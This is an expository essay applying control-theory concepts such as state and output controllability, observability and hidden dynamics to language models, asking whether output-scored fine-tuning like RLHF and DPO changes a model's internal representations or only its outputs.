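# Output controllability versus state controllability: can behavioural fine-tuning steer a model's internal states, or only its outputs?

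## State, output and control: the terms and how they apply to a language model

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to steer a system by choosing its inputs. It distinguishes steering a system's output, which someone outside can measure, from steering its state, which is everything inside the system that determines what it will do next. The distinction matters for large language models because developers shape them mostly by behavioural fine-tuning, which is further training scored only on the model's outputs. The question is whether such training can steer what happens inside the model or only its outputs.

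A household thermostat shows the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a thermostat that switches a heater on or off and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Suppose the same heater also warms a bedroom that has no thermometer. The thermostat can earn a perfect score while the bedroom climbs to 85°F, because the bedroom's temperature does not affect the score.

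The bedroom may be hot because no heating schedule would bring both rooms to the right temperature, or because a good schedule exists but scores no higher than a bad one. Strictly, controllability concerns only whether a suitable input exists. For fine-tuning, what the score rewards matters at least as much.

### The terms in a linear system

The state of a system is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determine its future behaviour, without any need to know its history. In the house, ignoring the weather, the state is the two room temperatures. The control input is whatever the controller can choose, here the heater setting. The output is the part or function of the state that an outside observer reads, here the living-room temperature.

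For the simplest systems, two equations hold all of this:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, a list of numbers, u(t) is the control input and y(t) is the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes without control input, which depends on how fast each room cools and how much heat leaks through the wall between them. B describes how much the heater warms each room. C picks out the output. With the living room listed first, C is the row [1 0], which multiplies the bedroom's temperature by zero.

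A system is state controllable if some control input can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Two identical rooms that always get equal heat are not state controllable, because the heater has no effect on the difference between their temperatures. A system is output controllable if some control input can move its output from any value to any other in finite time. The two rooms are output controllable, provided the heater can also cool. Neither property requires the system to stay at the target after reaching it.

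Full controllability is a strict requirement, so engineers often work instead with the reachable set, the set of states or outputs that the allowed control inputs can produce from a given starting state. This set depends on which inputs are allowed, so a weak heater has a smaller reachable set than a strong one in the same house.

A system is observable if an observer can work out its state from its inputs and outputs over time. An observer who records the living-room temperature and the heater setting can work out the bedroom temperature if heat leaks through the wall, but not if the wall is a perfect insulator. For linear systems, rank tests on a few matrices determine whether each of these properties holds.

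### Two control problems

A language model gives rise to two control problems, and they differ in what counts as the state.

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed at run time. The model uses the user's prompt to compute activations, the intermediate numbers for that text, and then produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the activations as the state, the input tokens as the control input and the token probabilities as the output.

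Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, instead define the state as the sequence of tokens so far. This definition is legitimate because the tokens determine the activations in an ordinary transformer with fixed weights. But it makes steering the state almost trivial, since the user types part of it. Bhargava and colleagues therefore study the output, and exclude cases in which the user writes the desired text into the sequence. They call a model output controllable if, for every starting text and every token sequence, some prompt leads the model to produce that sequence.

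Nobody can check that definition exhaustively, so they searched for short prompts that would force particular next tokens. They tested three models with 7 to 40 billion weights on excerpts from Wikipedia. By adding at most ten tokens, they could make the model produce the true next token at least 97% of the time. They could do the same for the 75 tokens that were already most likely at least 85% of the time.

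*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured attributes of a model's replies in ordinary dialogue, such as formality or length, and found that models are seldom fully controllable by prompting, even on simple tasks. This is compatible with the more optimistic finding of Bhargava and colleagues, who searched for the best prompt and asked for a single token. Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts, asked for a target range of replies from every starting point, and discarded outcomes that turned up too rarely. A strange prompt that works once in a million tries therefore counts as a success in Bhargava's study but is negligible in Cheng's.

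Both studies concern outputs. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, had earlier framed controllability in terms of the model's internal "state of mind" (their quotation marks). They argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful state if given the right prompt, though perhaps with small probability. The textbook definitions apply most directly to Mamba, a type of language model that passes a hidden state of fixed size from one token to the next. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) defines state controllability for Mamba as the ability of input tokens to steer that hidden state to any value, and output controllability as the ability to reach any desired output. Observability is then how much the model's predictions reveal about the hidden state.

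In training, the weights are no longer fixed. They become the state, the weight update becomes the control input, and the model's behaviour becomes the output. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes down a toy version:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of all n weights, u is the training algorithm's update, and y is a single measure of behaviour, such as a toxicity score. The vector c contains each weight's contribution to that score. In a real model the relation between weights and behaviour is not linear, and Perrier offers the equation only as the simplest stand-in.

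Even so, the toy model shows that state controllability is trivial if the update can be any vector, because one step can then take the weights anywhere, apart from the noise. Any limit on what fine-tuning can do inside the model must therefore come from how the training algorithm chooses the update. The toy model also shows that many changes to the weights don't affect the output. The score y is one number while w has n components, so moving the weights in any of the n − 1 independent directions at right angles to c leaves y unchanged. In a real model, an unseen direction is a change to the weights that alters no output on the training inputs.

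| | Run time | Training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Activations | Weights |
| Control input | Prompt | Weight update |
| Output | Text or next-token probabilities | Behaviour |
| How long the effect lasts | While the prompt is in use | Until someone changes the weights again |

The question about behavioural fine-tuning belongs to the training problem, but it also concerns activations. Activations depend on both the weights and the text, so a weight update generally changes the activations the model computes the next time it runs. In the training problem, activations are a second quantity that a researcher could read from the same weights, but behavioural fine-tuning does not include them in the score.

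A method can intervene inside a model but be evaluated on the model's outputs. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes adjusting a few internal variables of a frozen model at run time, yet it defines its goals as measures of the output. Behavioural fine-tuning is similar, since it changes the model's weights directly but is evaluated on the outputs they produce.

### What behavioural fine-tuning scores

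A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Later training turns it into a post-trained model, the kind that people chat with. Lambert gives both kinds the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, followed by loosely related fragments of internet text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two tidy sentences. Both outputs contain the fact, so the difference a reader notices is one of style, which alone is little evidence of what changed inside the model.

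Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest post-training method. People write demonstrations of good answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token in them. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, depends only on those probabilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

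Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole responses. In the InstructGPT version, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They then adjusted the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the model before this stage. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The reward model has activations of its own, but its input is text. It receives nothing from inside the model that it grades. The drift penalty compares output probabilities too, so it does not directly hold the internals in place.

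Lambert describes a newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Its reward also depends on the output.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as RLHF and show that a simpler loss can stand in for it. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

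−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Four probabilities enter the formula: those that the current model and the reference model π₀ give to each of the two responses. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

These methods all change weights throughout the network, and the activations change with them. But two models that give the same probabilities to the same texts get the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. A model's written reasoning counts as output here if the loss or reward depends on it.

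The developers of these methods knew about the gap. Rafailov and colleagues want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people hold, without asserting it in half its answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT researchers acknowledge that measuring honesty would require comparing the model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They could not infer this belief, so they measured whether the model's statements were true.

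### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers look for something like that belief in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a transformer computes for each token at each layer. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A representation is the way activations encode a concept. It is often a direction in that space, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

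One way to find a direction is to average the activations over sentences that express a concept, say anger, and subtract the average over sentences that do not. Activation steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs, which can push its text towards anger. Nosrati and colleagues note that steering leaves the weights unchanged and that its effect ends when the intervention stops. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, extracted such linear representations for general concepts and used them to steer several kinds of model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ability to steer a model this way appears partway through training, and at different stages even for concepts as close as anger and sadness.

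A probe is a simple model that detects a concept in a language model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then test it on new ones. High accuracy on the new examples shows that the information is present in the activations, but does not prove that the language model uses it. *LatentQA* (2024) describes a more flexible approach, in which a trained model takes activations and a plain-English question as input and answers in plain English.

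"Internal state" here means activations and weights that a researcher can measure. The phrase implies nothing about experience, and "belief" is shorthand for a pattern in those numbers. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues use a more neutral term, "learned feedback pattern", for a pattern in the activations that the model acquires during RLHF and that improves its performance on the fine-tuning task. They say it is unclear whether models accurately learn the preferences behind the feedback.

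### Three strengths of claim about internal change

The statement that fine-tuning "changed the model's internal state" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest change is an activation shift, in which a known concept becomes more or less active on given inputs but its encoding stays the same. For example, a model might have a direction that marks requests as dangerous, and fine-tuning on refusals might make that direction more active on questions about picking locks. A probe fitted before the fine-tuning still works afterwards, so a researcher can show the shift by applying the same probe to both versions of the model and comparing the readings.

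A representation change goes further, because it changes how the model encodes the concept itself. To detect one, a researcher has to find the concept's direction separately in each version of the model and compare the two. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) did this for base and post-trained models across several model families. The refusal direction differed between the two, and the base model's version had only limited effect when transferred to the post-trained model. The truthfulness direction was highly similar in both and transferred well. So post-training can change how a model encodes one concept while leaving another nearly as it was, and a result about refusal is poor evidence about truthfulness. Because the truthfulness direction is stable, researchers can use it to measure an activation shift for that concept, though stability alone does not show that a shift took place.

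The strongest claim is removal, which means that the concept or ability is gone and brief retraining cannot bring it back. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving instructions for making a toxin, and the model now refuses every such request. If a few dozen training examples restore the instructions in full, the ability was still in the weights and the fine-tuning had only kept the model from using it. The limit on what counts as brief is partly a matter of choice, since with enough data even a model that never had the ability could learn it. The fairest comparison is with a similar model of that kind. If the fine-tuned model relearns the ability much faster, some of the original ability survived.

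## What control theory proves about steering outputs and steering states

For a linear system, a short calculation shows whether an input can steer the state, the output, both or neither. Language models are not linear, so these results are only a guide to how they behave. But the results explain precisely how a controller can fully control the output while part of the internal state drifts, and when that cannot happen.

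### The two rank tests

Take the linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) again, with n state variables and m outputs, and let the input also affect the output directly through a matrix D, so that y(t) = Cx(t) + Du(t). Running the state equation for n steps gives

x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1)

The controller has no say over the first term. The rest is a sum of the columns of B, AB and so on, and the controller chooses how much of each to add. It can therefore reach every state only if those columns point in n independent directions. The number of independent directions among a matrix's columns is its rank, so the system is state controllable exactly when

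[B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

Steps after the nth add no new reachable directions, because by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower powers.

The output is C times the state plus the direct term, so the same reasoning shows that the system is output controllable exactly when

[CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B, D] has rank m.

*Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016) derives this condition for systems without D, using an argument similar to the one for the state test. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024) trace the condition to 1960 in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*.

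The two-room house shows how the tests work. Suppose that each hour a room keeps 80% of its own warmth, measured relative to the outdoors, and gains 10% of the other room's. If the heater warms both rooms equally, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9). These point in the same direction, so the rank is 1, and no heating schedule can affect the difference between the rooms. If the bedroom instead gets half as much heat as the living room, B is (1, 0.5) and AB is (0.85, 0.5). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2, and a single heater can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures, provided it can also cool.

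The heater may have to add and remove a lot of heat to reach a target. Suppose both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and the aim is to have the bedroom one degree warmer two hours later with the living room unchanged. The heater must first add enough heat to warm the living room by 13.3 degrees and then remove enough to cool it by 11.3. The rank test shows only whether a system is controllable, so engineers also use the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how strongly inputs push the state in each direction. If the Gramian is close to having no inverse, some targets need very large inputs. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) uses the output version, which is the state Gramian multiplied by C on the left and by the transpose of C on the right.

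### Is output controllability weaker?

*Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* describes output controllability as "a weaker property" than state controllability. This is correct when D is zero and C has full row rank, which means that no output is a fixed combination of the others. Papers often leave these two conditions unstated.

Under those conditions, state controllability implies output controllability because the output test matrix is C multiplied by the state test matrix. If the inputs can produce every state, and every output value corresponds to some state, then the inputs can produce every output value. The converse is false, because in the house with equal heating the controller can set the living-room temperature but not the difference between the rooms.

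If a second thermometer sits next to the first and both readings count as outputs, C has two identical rows, and no heating schedule can make one thermometer read 68 while the other reads 72. The house with unequal heating is then state controllable but not output controllable. A language model has a similar constraint, since its next-token probabilities must sum to one and no input can set them all independently. This exception is a little artificial, because nobody would ask for such outputs, and it disappears once the targets are limited to outputs that some state can produce.

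A nonzero D cannot stop state controllability from implying output controllability, because it only adds columns to the matrix in the output test. But it can make output controllability nearly meaningless as evidence about the state. If B is zero and D is one, the input passes straight to the output without affecting the state. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a user typing the desired answer into the transcript, a case Bhargava and colleagues excluded.

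So state controllability is the stronger property in the cases that matter here, and the two are the same if the output is the whole state. But results about states do not always carry over to outputs. Full-state control can be checked with a shortcut test based on the eigenvalues of A, which are the growth factors of the system's natural patterns of motion. Montanari and colleagues found that a published version of this test for outputs was wrong for some systems. Their counterexample is a chain in which the third variable drives the second and the second drives the first. The input enters at the first variable, so it can never affect the second. The shortcut test classifies the second variable as a controllable output, but the rank test correctly shows that it is not.

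### A steady output with a growing state behind it

A system with two variables shows how large the gap can get. Let

A = diag(0.5, 1.2), B = (1, 0), C = (1, 0), D = 0

At each step, the first variable halves and then has the input added to it, while the second grows by 20%. The output is the first variable alone. The state test matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so its rank is 1, but state controllability requires rank 2. The output test matrix is [1, 0.5, 0], which has rank 1, as required for controllability of a single output.

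The controller can move the output from its present value y to any target r in one step by applying r − 0.5y, and can keep it there forever by applying 0.5r at every later step. While the output stays at r, the second variable keeps growing. If it started at 1, it is at 1.2 after one step, about 2.5 after five, about 6.2 after ten and above 9,000 after fifty.

A system's zero dynamics are the motion that remains inside it while the input holds the output at zero. Here, they consist of the second variable growing by a factor of 1.2 at each step. With a factor of 0.8, the variable would have shrunk to about 0.1 after ten steps, but the system would still have failed the state test. Failing that test therefore doesn't show that anything is going wrong inside the system. To tell whether something is, one has to know how the uncontrolled part behaves when left alone.

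Gilbert (1963) proved in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* that feedback cannot change an uncontrollable variable of this kind, however the controller uses its measurements.

### Four kinds of hidden variable

In the example, the input does not affect the second variable, and the variable is not visible in the output. The Kalman decomposition divides every linear system into up to four parts, according to whether the input affects each part and whether the part is visible in the output (Friedland, *Controllability and Observability*). Most systems need a change of coordinates first, but the two variables in the example are already separate.

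The second variable in the example can fall into any of the four classes, depending on B and C. Every row of the table keeps A from the example and starts the first variable at 0 and the second at 1. In each row, the controller brings the output to zero at the first step and keeps it there. All four systems are output controllable.

| Does the input affect the second variable? | Does the output show it? | B | C | Second variable after ten steps |
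|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 6.2 |
| No | Yes | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 6.2, with the first variable at −6.2 to cancel it |
| Yes | No | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 6.2 |
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.14 |

When the output is the sum of the two variables and the input cannot affect the second, the controller brings the output to zero by driving the first variable to an equal and opposite value. The output is then exactly zero even though both variables are large.

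Behavioural fine-tuning most resembles the case in which the input affects the second variable but the output does not show that variable, since training can change every weight but scores only behaviour. This system is state controllable, and an input of about −2.06 followed by one of about 1.03 would bring both variables to zero in two steps. But the output would drop to −2.06 in between, so a controller that must keep the output at zero throughout can only apply no input and let the second variable grow. The comparison is inexact because training can move weights in directions that do not affect the scored outputs. In both cases, though, a score based on the output does not reward correcting what the output does not show.

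When Gilbert was writing, engineers usually described a system by its transfer function, a formula that relates outputs to inputs. He proved that the transfer function represents only the part of the system that the input affects and that affects the output. Friedland's textbook example has four state variables, one of each kind, but behaves from the outside exactly like a system with only one. Gilbert warned of "hidden instabilities" in the remaining parts. If their variables grow large enough, small effects that the linear equations leave out may start to matter, or the machine may break.

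He also showed that inspecting components one at a time does not rule this out, because two components that are each fully controllable and observable can lose both properties when connected in series.

### When outputs reveal the state

The gap narrows if the outputs carry enough information about the state. A linear system with n state variables is observable when the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked into one matrix, have rank n. An observer who knows the system and records its inputs and outputs for n steps can calculate the state exactly. In the original example the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the rank is 1 and the observer can't calculate the second variable, however long they record.

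Montanari and colleagues study functional observability, which means that a system's inputs and outputs determine a chosen part of its state, even if the rest stays hidden. To test for it, one adds to the observability matrix a row that picks out that part. If the rank does not rise, the outputs already contain the information. This requirement is much weaker than observability of the whole state, and it is often enough, for example when someone only needs to know whether a machine is overheating.

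Even in an observable system, holding the outputs at their targets for long enough fixes the state only if the inputs are known too. Take the version of the example in the last row of the table, where the second variable shrank to 0.14, and let the output include only a tenth of that variable instead of all of it, so that C is (1, 0.1). The system still passes both the state test and the observability test. Yet when the controller holds the output at zero, the second variable now grows by about 14% a step and reaches 3.4 after ten steps. The input has to grow as well, and this is the only outward sign of the problem. An observer would need a record of the inputs as well as the outputs to calculate the second variable exactly.

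In this family of systems, holding the output at zero makes the second variable decay if its weight in the output is above 0.4, and grow if the weight is below 0.4. A small weight is therefore enough for an observer to infer the hidden variable from the output, but not enough for control of the output to stop it from growing.

If the input and output of an observable system both stay constant for long enough, the state must be constant too. In the two-variable case, three identical readings under the same input are enough, because the first two readings and the last two give the same calculated state. So a controller that can hold the output of an observable system steady with a constant input also holds its state steady.

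### Hitting a target and holding it

A system can be controllable without being able to stay at its target. For example, a driver who controls a car's acceleration can reach any position at any speed, so the car is state controllable. But the car cannot stay at one position while moving at 30 miles per hour.

*Tracking controllability for finite-dimensional linear systems* (2024) covers the general case of making outputs follow a path over time. Controllability allows a controller to steer the state at a final time, whereas tracking constrains the output at every moment. If there are several outputs, their paths have to be compatible. For example, the path for speed has to match how position changes. When the controller can't track every output exactly, it may still be able to track one output or one weighted combination of outputs.

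The house with unequal heating has the same limitation. Its single heater can bring the two rooms to any pair of temperatures for an instant, but it can hold only the pairs that lie on one line. This is because, under constant heating, the bedroom always settles 80% as far above the outdoor temperature as the living room.

Fine-tuning is unusual in that training can keep the weights at any values it can reach, because they stay fixed once training stops. The difference between reaching a target and staying there matters again when the model runs, since a model that gives the right answer once may not keep giving it over a long conversation.

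### What prompts can reach

No simple rank test exists for systems as nonlinear as language models, so researchers who study prompting rely on assumptions, search or sampling.

Soatto and colleagues define a model's "state of mind" as the window of tokens it is currently reading, not its activations. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that the model treats as equivalent, and call a model controllable if, for each meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to it with probability close to one. They then prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a user to control the last few tokens in a conversation. The necessary condition is that, for any recent tokens and any possible next token, some choice of older tokens makes the model produce that next token. The sufficient condition is far more demanding. With every other token fixed, changing one particular token must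 be enough to produce every possible next token, each from exactly one choice. This is hard to believe of any real model and its whole vocabulary. They postulate that a well-trained model comes close to meeting the condition for meanings instead of tokens, and their conclusion depends on that postulate.

Bhargava and colleagues objected that excluding meaningless text makes such results hard to use, since a strange string of tokens may be what steers a model. They instead searched for prompts that would produce a chosen token. The 97% success rate for the true next token came from 5,000 excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens, and the figure of at least 85% for the 75 most likely tokens came from 25 excerpts. When they drew the target at random from the whole likelihood ranking, ten added tokens were enough in only 46% of cases for Falcon-7B, one of their three models. Yet some of the least likely tokens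 became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added. All of these success rates are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The experiment treated the token sequence as the state, so it tested only whether some text leads to other text. These percentages don't measure activations, and a model could pass with any internals that produce the right token.

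The same paper also contains a separate theorem about a model's internals, specifically self-attention, the part of a transformer in which the representations of different tokens exchange information. An attention layer's output is the sum of contributions from the existing text and the added prompt. If the existing text pushes the output too strongly away from a target, a short prompt cannot cancel the push. Bhargava and colleagues prove that a target is unreachable when the part of the existing text's contribution at right angles to the target is larger than kγ, where k is the number of prompt tokens and γ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the permitted size of the inputs. Longer prompts can therefore cancel a stronger push. The theorem covers only a single layer, and a target it does not rule out may still be unreachable.

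Cheng and colleagues sampled prompts, which let them attach guarantees to their results. Suppose they sort the possible outcomes into ten bins and want to be 95% sure of finding every bin that turns up at least 5% of the time. By their formula, 104 sampled dialogues from a given opening prompt are enough for any model.

In one test, three models with three to four billion weights had to write stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, and were told after each reply how far off they were. A level counted as controllable if at least 90% of opening prompts could lead to it. Without examples in the prompt, no model covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Replies often overshot the requested level even though the feedback included both the request and the result, so a model that could reach a level did not necessarily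 stay there. Larger models did better, but with no examples and only one turn, a 14-billion-weight model still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines what text reveals about a model's activations. Infinitely many activation patterns could lead a model to produce any given word. But the tokens determine an ordinary transformer's activations, so an observer who knows the model and sees all of the text can work them out. If the provider adds a system prompt that the user does not see, different sequences of activations can produce the same visible text. The result also depends on knowing the weights, which fine-tuning changes, so the observability of a fixed model does not extend to a model in training.

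Prompts can be used to change activations deliberately. In 14 open-weight models, an instruction to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence made the model's representation of that word stronger than an instruction not to think about it. This changes the activations for only one concept at a time, which is far short of state controllability. Prompts could never achieve state controllability in the strict sense. A prompt is a string of separate tokens, so the possible prompts form a list, and no list can cover a continuous space of activations. Cheng and colleagues call the same obstacle for outputs the "discrete bottleneck", and avoid it by accepting any result within a set distance of the target. Weight updates have no such bottleneck, because training can change each weight by any amount.

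## What theory says about training on outputs alone

Unlike the control input in many engineered systems, a training update can change every weight, so the limits of behavioural fine-tuning come from its loss. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights only in directions that alter what the loss measures.

A developer could in principle score the weights as well as the outputs. Perrier does this in the linear model of training by adding a penalty for the distance between the current weights and a target set of weights. But nobody knows which weights a language model ought to have. Without that penalty, the linear model is a simple model of behavioural fine-tuning.

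### Two weights and one output

Suppose a model has two weights, w = (3, −1), and its output is their sum, y = c·w = 2, where c = (1, 1). The target is 0 and the loss is y²/2. The gradient of the loss is yc, so each step of gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount. Training stops at w = (2, −2), where the output is 0 but the difference between the weights is still 4, as it was at the start.

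Any pair of weights that sums to zero would have been a perfect solution, and gradient descent converged to the one closest to the starting point. A model that started at (103, −101) would have produced the same outputs at every step and ended at (102, −102). Training doesn't change the weights along the unseen direction (1, −1), so their component in that direction keeps its pretrained value.

If a second trained output, perhaps from a different prompt, has c = (1, −1) and a target of 0, then only w = (0, 0) satisfies both targets, and gradient descent converges to it. In general, a linear model with n weights and k independent trained outputs has n − k unseen directions. Varied training inputs therefore leave fewer unseen directions than repetitive ones. For example, adding an output with c = (2, 2) wouldn't help, because it depends on the same sum as the first. A loss on activations could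 also constrain an unseen direction.

Weak measurements help only slowly. If the second output has c = (0.1, −0.1), gradient descent corrects the difference between the weights 100 times more slowly than it corrects the sum. By the time the error in the first output has fallen by 99%, the difference has shrunk by less than 5%.

If a model with 7 billion weights is fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations of 300 tokens each, the loss depends on 3 million probabilities, one for each token. There are therefore at least 6.997 billion independent directions in which a tiny change to the weights affects none of those probabilities, to a first approximation. This count overstates the freedom that matters, since many of these changes may have little effect whatever text the model is given.

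Practical training methods do move weights along unseen directions, but not towards a target chosen for the model's behaviour. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so its steps need not follow c. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Random noise in the updates, which Perrier's equation includes, can make the weights drift slowly.

### Deep networks with the same outputs

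In a deep network, the closest equivalent of c is the gradient of an output, which lists how strongly each weight affects that output. This gradient changes as the weights change, so a direction that has no effect on the trained outputs at the start of training may affect them a few steps later. The linear analysis is exact only for a very small update.

Layers also create curved families of settings that give the same output. For example, a network might multiply its input x by a to get a hidden value, then multiply that by b to get the output. The settings (a, b) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1) all give the output 6x, but the hidden values are x, 2x and 6x.

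Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for networks with two linear layers of any size and found that the hidden representations can be almost arbitrary. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant. The first layer can also map input directions that never occur in the training data to any hidden representation.

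Some extra requirements remove most of this freedom. Among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the training data fully determine how similar any two items' representations are, and only rotations and reflections remain free. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights must also use representations that reflect the task. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not have this effect. These results describe which solutions exist, regardless of how they are found, so they do not show that ordinary training would ever produce representations unrelated to the task.

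### When equal outputs fix the final representation

Language models have a feature that ties their last layer closely to their outputs. The model turns a text x into a final representation f(x), a list of M numbers, and stores a vector g(y) of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary. The next-token probabilities are then

p(y|x) proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. They also proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every text, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch or skew the space but cannot lose information.

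The proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one linear equation for f′(x). With M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, we can solve these equations to get f′(x) = A f(x). The matrix A depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

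The theorem's diversity condition requires the differences between token vectors to span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a much smaller M, so the condition is easy to meet.

This result means that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model's final representation, a suitably adjusted probe can read it equally well from the other's. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for several linear properties that researchers have found in language models. Under certain conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have such a property or none do.

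They also worked out what happens when diversity fails. Suppose the final representation has three dimensions but all differences between token vectors lie in a plane. The coordinate perpendicular to the plane doesn't affect any probability, so two models with identical outputs can differ in it arbitrarily. Only the part of the representation that affects the probabilities is fixed up to a linear map. This also explains the elephant, since a hidden layer can differ from a linear map of another only in dimensions that don't affect the outputs.

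For fine-tuning, the important condition is that the probabilities match. The proof works one text at a time, so a match on the training texts fixes the final representation only on those texts. Supervised fine-tuning does not require even that match, because it does not specify how the model divides probability among the alternatives to each demonstrated token.

### Nearly equal outputs

Trained models never match exactly, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when they match only approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their final representations are far from any linear map of each other.

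Nielsen and colleagues' construction uses confident models. When a model gives almost all the probability to one token, the other tokens contribute very little to the KL divergence, but the ratios between their small probabilities contain much of the information about where a text lies in the representation space. Nielsen and colleagues took one model, rearranged its clusters of texts and the matching token vectors to make a second, and then lengthened the token vectors of both. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity between their representations, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at or below 0.001.

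A small KL penalty in RLHF therefore does not guarantee that the final representation stayed similar. But fine-tuning starts from the original weights and often doesn't move them far, whereas Nielsen and colleagues could construct any pair of models they liked.

They also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In one classifier the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between cars and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This shows that models with nearly equal performance can have different representations. It is weaker evidence that models with nearly equal outputs can, because the KL divergence between the classifiers was above 1. The researchers had also limited the final representation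 to two dimensions, which leaves little room for the clusters.

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between outputs, which compares log-probabilities and so gives weight to unlikely tokens. If this distance is small enough, the representations must be similar. The guarantee weakens as M grows, and even the CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In a separate set of small classifiers, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, so large models may differ less than the worst case allows.

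### Earlier layers

None of these theorems about language models covers the layers before the last, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the results to those layers as an open problem. Researchers know more about simpler networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The output of such a network bends where a neuron switches on or off, and the positions of the bends carry information about the hidden layers.

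Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, studied ReLU networks in which the input and every hidden layer have at least two units. They proved that each such design has a whole region of weight settings where the outputs on all inputs determine every layer's weights, up to the order of the neurons and a rescaling, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights, including the constant terms. At suitable settings, ten independent changes to these weights affect the outputs, and the other three only rescale a neuron.

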